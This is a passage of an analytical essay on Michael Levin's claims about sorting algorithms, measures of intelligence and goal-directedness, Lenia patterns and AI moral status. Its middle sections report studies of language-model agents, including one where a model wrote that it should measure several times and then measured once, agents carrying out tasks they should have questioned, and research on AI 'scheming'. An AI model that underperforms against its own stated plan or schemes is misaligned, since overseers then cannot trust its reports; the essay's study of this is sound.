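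Levin has suggested at least two ways to measure degrees of intelligence. One, in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, estimates it by how well a system reaches good states without getting stuck in one that is only locally best. His example is a dog that has to move away from its goal to get round a fence. Bubble sort would do poorly on this test because its numbers never get past an immovable cell.

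His more recent measure, with Chis-Ciure, gives a number:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

This K is unrelated to Legg and Hutter's. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means it searches ten times more efficiently. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an amoeba following a chemical trail is about 200 times more efficient than chance, which gives a K of 2.3. They estimate about 10²¹ times for a flatworm, or a K of 21. When researchers place the worm in barium, its head bursts, and it regrows one that tolerates barium by adjusting a very small number of genes.

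Bubble sort scores far higher than either. Swapping neighbours at random would take roughly 10¹⁵⁸ swaps to put 100 numbers in order, while the cells need about 2,449. That gives a K of about 154.6, more than 130 orders of magnitude ahead of the flatworm.

K depends mostly on the size of the problem. The same few lines of code score about 5 with ten cells and about 2,562 with a thousand. A table with a row for every order of 100 numbers would score about 158, higher than the cells score with 100 numbers, if each rearrangement counted as one step. K measures how much searching a system avoids, but not whether someone else had already worked out the solution.

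Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K applies only to a particular problem and is only as good as the blind search used as its baseline. This sensible restriction rules out saying that the array is cleverer than a flatworm. But they also want to put amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on the same scale, which requires a way to compare different problems.

Another option is to measure the range of problems a system can handle. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) extends James's definition in this direction by adding the ability to move on to new kinds of problem. Such a measure would have to account for cases like rearranging four numbers into any of their 24 possible orders. With 24 possible starting orders, that makes 576 tasks. Bubble sort succeeds in 24 of them, because it always ends in increasing order. An array that never moves also succeeds in 24, the tasks where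 the starting order is already the target.

All systems whose final order depends only on the starting order, and not on the target, get the same score. A system can score higher only if it can get information about the target, or if the scale gives some targets more weight than others. Legg and Hutter would give more weight to targets that are simple to describe, and Chollet to those that matter to people. Either weighting would probably rank bubble sort above the array that never moves, since increasing order is both simple and useful. Chollet would still give bubble sort no credit for a skill it never had to learn.

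## What follows for attributing cognition to artificial systems

Levin studied sorting algorithms partly because he suspects that much larger machines behave in ways their makers have missed. He explains why in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, where he also doubts that a language model's statements are a good guide to how it tends to behave.

### From bubble sort to language models

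His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Bubble sort is a few lines of code that people have studied for over 60 years, and it still does things that the code doesn't mention.
2. Living things also do more than their parts would suggest. Levin would find it very surprising if both ends of the range had this property, with a "valley of death" in between.
3. AI systems, networks of robots and financial structures therefore probably have unnoticed tendencies too.
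4. A language model talks because people trained it to talk. Its unnoticed tendencies, which Levin calls "side quests", may have nothing to do with language, so "watching the language part may be a total red herring".

He says nobody knows how closely what a machine does beyond its main task depends on that task, though he thinks evolution ties the two together in organisms. He also admits that the sample is small, since his team had looked at about five other systems, one of them even simpler than bubble sort.

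The conclusion of the third step is almost certainly true, but the sorting results are hardly needed to support it. Training produces a language model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, without anyone writing that behaviour line by line, and developers find out what the model does by running it. The sorting results would add something if they gave a reason to expect the same *kind* of tendency in a language model, but it's hard to see how they could. Cells that follow the same rules cluster because cells with different rules start moving at different times and cover different distances along one row, and a language model has no obvious counterpart to that row.

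The fourth step requires distinguishing what people force a machine to do from what else it does. This is harder for a language model than it seems to be for a sorting array, whose code contains rules about order but none about algotypes. The program that runs a language model contains no rules about English, so if "the algorithm" means that program, fluent English is itself a side quest. If it means the trained network, including its weights, then the algorithm determines the probability of every output, and nothing the model does is a side quest. Levin could instead define a side quest as whatever the developers didn't train for. That definition is workable, but it implies that a tendency stops being the system's own as soon as a developer notices it and decides to reward it.

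Levin defines an intrinsic motivation in the same way, as something the algorithm neither forbids nor prescribes. The rules, the starting order and the timing of the moves together determine every cluster in the array, so "not prescribed" can mean only that the code contains no explicit instruction to cluster. By that standard, a car's side effects, such as warming the air behind it, would also count as intrinsic motivations.

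He also points out that the program ran no extra steps to produce the clustering, and he suspects that useful computation might be possible without extra steps too. By-products usually require no extra steps. To use this one, somebody would need a problem whose answer is the arrangement of algotypes halfway through a sort, and would then have to run extra steps to read it.

### A tendency or a motive?

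A modest conclusion is that people should test systems, because having the code doesn't tell them everything a system will do. It's easy to confuse this with the stronger conclusion that the tendencies they find are motives.

The sorting study supports the modest conclusion. Three of the best-known algorithms in computing clustered when mixed, and there is no sign that anyone had predicted this.

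The strong conclusion has much weaker support. Levin told Fridman that clustering is what the array "wants to do", and that it "will cluster as much as you let it". The study's results contradict the second statement, because arrays with repeated numbers clustered much less than sorting allowed. No one tested whether clusters form again after being broken up, which is the minimum evidence needed to attribute a motive.

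*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a test of language models similar to the repeated-number experiment, adapted from a cognitive science experiment in which participants pick their own goals. Most of the models chose easy goals and repeated their last choice more often than people did. Most also favoured the first goal available, which people did not. Nobody could have learned this by reading the models' code, so the modest conclusion holds. But the preference for the first option probably comes from how the models process lists, and calling it a motive would not explain it any further.

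Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a better candidate for a side quest in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a small grid and asked it to move to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Where two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers conjecture that it had learned to link keys with progress in games during training. If they are right, this side quest came from the same text the model learned to talk from, and Levin's suspicion that a model's side quests may be unrelated to its talking is wrong in at least this case.

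### Morgan's canon and the two kinds of error

A psychologist who wanted to avoid attributing a motive to the key would probably appeal to Morgan's canon, the rule against crediting a higher ability where a lower one would explain the behaviour. Conwy Lloyd Morgan introduced it to make the study of animal minds more scientific. *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement about how to apply it. Some treat it as a preference for simple explanations, which critics consider an unreliable guide to the truth. Others treat it as a safeguard against our habit of seeing ourselves in animals, and require researchers to rule out basic mechanisms before crediting an animal with a higher ability.

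Zhang and colleagues want estimates of agency to be accurate, not just low, and they think the canon has become riskier over time. They say people could safely treat machines as passive and humans as smart in the early days of computers, but bioengineering and AI have made that assumption unreliable. In their view, anyone who treats an advanced, reprogrammable system as a dumb machine will predict and control it badly.

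The objection is reasonable, but the sorting array is a poor example of it. The low estimate is accurate here, because a few lines of code account for everything the array does and predict the results with frozen cells better than its supposed goal does. The canon is more likely to mislead when nobody can follow the mechanism, as with a tadpole's face or a large neural network.

The argument about costs also mixes a point about belief with a point about action. Let p be the probability that a system has some ability, M the cost of missing it and W the cost of wrongly assuming it. Acting as if the system has the ability is worthwhile when:

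p × M > (1 − p) × W

If missing a real ability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to test for the ability when its probability is above 1/10. Researchers who think there is a 20% chance that damaged tissue will respond to a simple high-level signal should probably try the signal. They should still report the chance as 20%, because the stakes don't affect how likely the ability is.

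Zhang and colleagues say that overestimates lead to "low efficiency", which understates the problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers badly wanted a remarkable result and often over-interpreted what the animals did. It argues that a whole field can spend years on weak evidence while the press reports each finding with fanfare. It doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

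*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) compares some neural networks to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner. The networks recognise objects as well as people do, but their accuracy collapses when the images are altered in ways no person would notice. In both cases a simple control exposed the mistake. The undamaged array serves as a similar control in the sorting study, because its sortedness falls and recovers even with no obstacle present.

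People can also underestimate the cognitive abilities of artificial systems. In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways this happens. People may overlook an incidental factor that keeps a language model from showing an ability it has, or dismiss the model's way of doing something as not real competence because humans do it differently.

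The first mistake is a risk with the arrays, since the bubble rule might work better around an obstacle on a grid than in a single row. The second charge is unfounded, because sceptics who object that no number gets past an immovable cell under that rule would say the same of a human clerk who never got a number past it.

### Patterns that turn away from blind spots

Levin has since co-written *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), a study with a much better obstacle. It uses Lenia, a cellular automaton whose cells can take any value from 0 to 1. At each step, a fixed function converts the weighted average of the values around a cell into growth or decay of that cell's value. Some starting patterns hold their shape as they move across the grid, and the researchers call these patterns creatures.

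They then made parts of the grid invisible. A cell near an invisible region averages only the cells that remain visible. If four equally weighted cells have the values 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, their average is 0.3. Hiding the two empty cells raises it to 0.6. Averaging this way is equivalent to assuming that the hidden part resembles the visible part, and it disturbs growth on the side of the pattern nearest the hidden region.

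The team tested four patterns in ten environments. In each environment, every pattern started at the centre and set off once in each of 360 directions, for 14,400 runs in total. Three patterns tended to turn away from the invisible regions, and the team named this behaviour agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown.

- O2u went straight until the region came within range of its cells, then curved away, more strongly as it got nearer.
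- K6s often travelled along the region's edge.
- K4s also skirted edges. In some head-on encounters it collapsed into a pulsing shape and came out again going the other way.
- S1s didn't turn. It usually disintegrated when it met a region.

This is stronger evidence than the dips in sortedness. O2u changes course when it nears an invisible region and ends up somewhere it wouldn't otherwise have gone, while an array's sortedness dips whether or not a cell is frozen.

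To find out why the patterns turn, Cool and colleagues hid a three-by-three patch of cells at every point of each pattern's body, one patch at a time. In all four patterns, hiding a patch on the right side caused a turn to the left, and vice versa. The patches that caused the biggest turns were next to those that destroyed the pattern, and a big turn always came after a long recovery in which the pattern was very distorted.

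Their explanation treats each pattern as an *attractor*, a set of states that a system settles into and returns to after a moderate disturbance. For example, a marble pushed up the side of a long, level gutter rolls back to the bottom, though perhaps further along, because the gutter is the same along its whole length. Lenia's rules are the same in every direction, so a pattern can regain its shape but face a new way. O2u's front has zones that make it turn before the damage reaches its core. Disturbing most parts of S1s's front breaks the pattern up before it can turn.

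The researchers also describe the pattern in terms of goals, the basic one being to keep its shape. This fits the sorting study's definition of a minimal goal fairly well, since the patterns return to their shape after damage. Avoiding the unknown needn't be a second goal, because it follows from how the shape recovers. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns could have turned towards the unknown instead of away from it. The goal description is useful for the three survivors, but the dynamical description also covers S1s and relates the size of a turn to where the disturbance falls.

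The Lenia study examined only four patterns and one type of disturbance, and nobody can yet tell from Lenia's rules alone which patterns will turn. Levin's advice to run the experiment is therefore more useful for Lenia than for sorting.

Cool and colleagues also discuss Francis Heylighen's proposal that goal-directedness is the tendency to return to an attractor. Heylighen requires the system to be far from equilibrium, which excludes trivial cases such as a ball in a bowl. Cool and colleagues would drop that requirement, because Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy, and would place the ball, Lenia's creatures and people on a single scale. They hope to build the scale from the properties of attractors but haven't yet done so.

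### Measuring goal-directedness

AI researchers have tried to build such scales, mainly because they worry about what strongly goal-directed systems might do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's test of usefulness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of competence than by guessing at random.

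In their main example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the most possible for a choice between two options.

A single comparison in bubble sort has the same structure. Two neighbours start in order or out of order, the rule swaps them or leaves them, and they end in order or out of order. The rule always leaves them in order, so it also scores 0.69. The measure compares goal-directed behaviour only with random guessing, not with a simple reflex, so a perfect reflex gets the maximum score.

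MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on a small grid world, not on language models. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative, because any fixed behaviour perfectly serves the goal of behaving in exactly that way. This gives some support to Levin's view that text alone is a poor guide to goals, though his reason is different.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did test language models. They wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability, so they first measured how well each model did the parts of a task on their own. Their score is:

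goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 19 cm. If the model builds an 18 cm tower, it scores (18 − 15) ÷ (19 − 15), or 0.75.

Each measurement of a block had some error, so the models needed to measure each block several times. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each one only once. No model used its abilities fully on every task, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still current.

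By this measure, too, bubble sort gets a perfect score of 1. It keeps that score when a cell is frozen in place, because it still reaches the best order that swaps between neighbours allow. A few lines of code would therefore outscore every language model in the study on the harder tasks. Everitt and colleagues could accept this result, because their measure concerns how fully a system works towards a goal somebody has given it. They say they didn't test whether the models had goals of their own. A low score might even be a sign of such a goal, for example a habit of keeping answers short that the model picked up in training.

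Later tests found both too little persistence and too much. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to collect a set number of valid items. The agents often managed 50 items but succeeded in only three of nine attempts at 100. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gave computer-use agents tasks they should have questioned, such as setting up 20,000 gigabytes of disk space as overflow memory. On average, the agents set out to do the task anyway in 80.8% of cases. An agent can evidently stop before finishing one task and start another that it should have questioned, so a single score for goal-directedness does not distinguish these problems.

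Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough, so they also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from their model's internal activity. It identified the contents of a square correctly about 70% of the time, and it located the model and its goal approximately. On average, 58% of the model's poor moves would have been good ones on the reconstructed map. Many of its errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses this map, because editing its internal activity changed its moves as intended only when they edited every layer at once.

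For bubble sort, the same kind of inspection takes a minute and finds no map to decode.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these measures can be objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese a mouse is seeking and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so moving at random works as well as any plan. Similarly, an array of identical numbers stays sorted whatever its cells do. They also ask how anyone could tell a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, though researchers can still usefully compare systems scored with the same model.

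### From competence to moral status

None of these scores measures whether anything matters to the system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave aside the "thorny debates of 1st-person consciousness", but they also list "serious ethical lapses" among the consequences of underestimating agency. Underestimating a machine's agency wrongs the machine only if agency matters morally in itself or is a sign of something else that does, and Zhang and colleagues do not argue for either claim.

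To get from the sorting results to a claim about welfare, someone would have to add several premises.

- Some states are good or bad *for* the system, and not merely nearer to or further from a target. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin described a system with an inner perspective as one that "has valence and cares about the outcome of things".
- The competence that researchers observed is evidence of such states. Thermostats are competent at holding a temperature, and few people worry about them.
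- There is a definite subject, whether that is a cell, the array or the computer.
- Somebody can tell which states are the good ones.

The last premise is a problem even for someone who accepts the others. If the array wants to cluster and people force it to sort, every completed sort of 100 different numbers thwarts it, but if it wants to be in order, every completed sort satisfies it. The runs are identical in both cases, so the data give no reason to prefer either reading.

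Whether an artificial system can have welfare also depends on what welfare is. Many philosophers think that it requires experience, such as pleasure or pain. Others think that getting what you want is good for you even if you feel nothing. On the second view, a system with desires could have welfare without being conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that people may tentatively credit language models with beliefs and desires, provided they understand these in an undemanding way, while being much more cautious about consciousness. But the less a desire involves, the less it seems to matter whether the system gets what it desires. If a desire is only a tendency to bring about some state, then switching off a computer in the middle of a sort frustrates up to 100 desires. Most people would conclude that a desire has to involve more than that to matter morally.

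The usefulness of describing a system in terms of goals also doesn't settle whether it has cognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that adopting the intentional stance assumes nothing about what the system is really like. The same is true of Levin's axis of persuadability. Showing that rewards change what a machine does leaves open whether it enjoys them.

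Mistakes about moral status can cause harm whether they attribute too much or too little. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites Robert Wortham's warning that treating machines as human-like leads to "moral confusion" about their status, and Joanna Bryson's conclusion that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations. Bryson's rule would avoid the problem, but developers can follow it only if they know which features of a machine would create such obligations.
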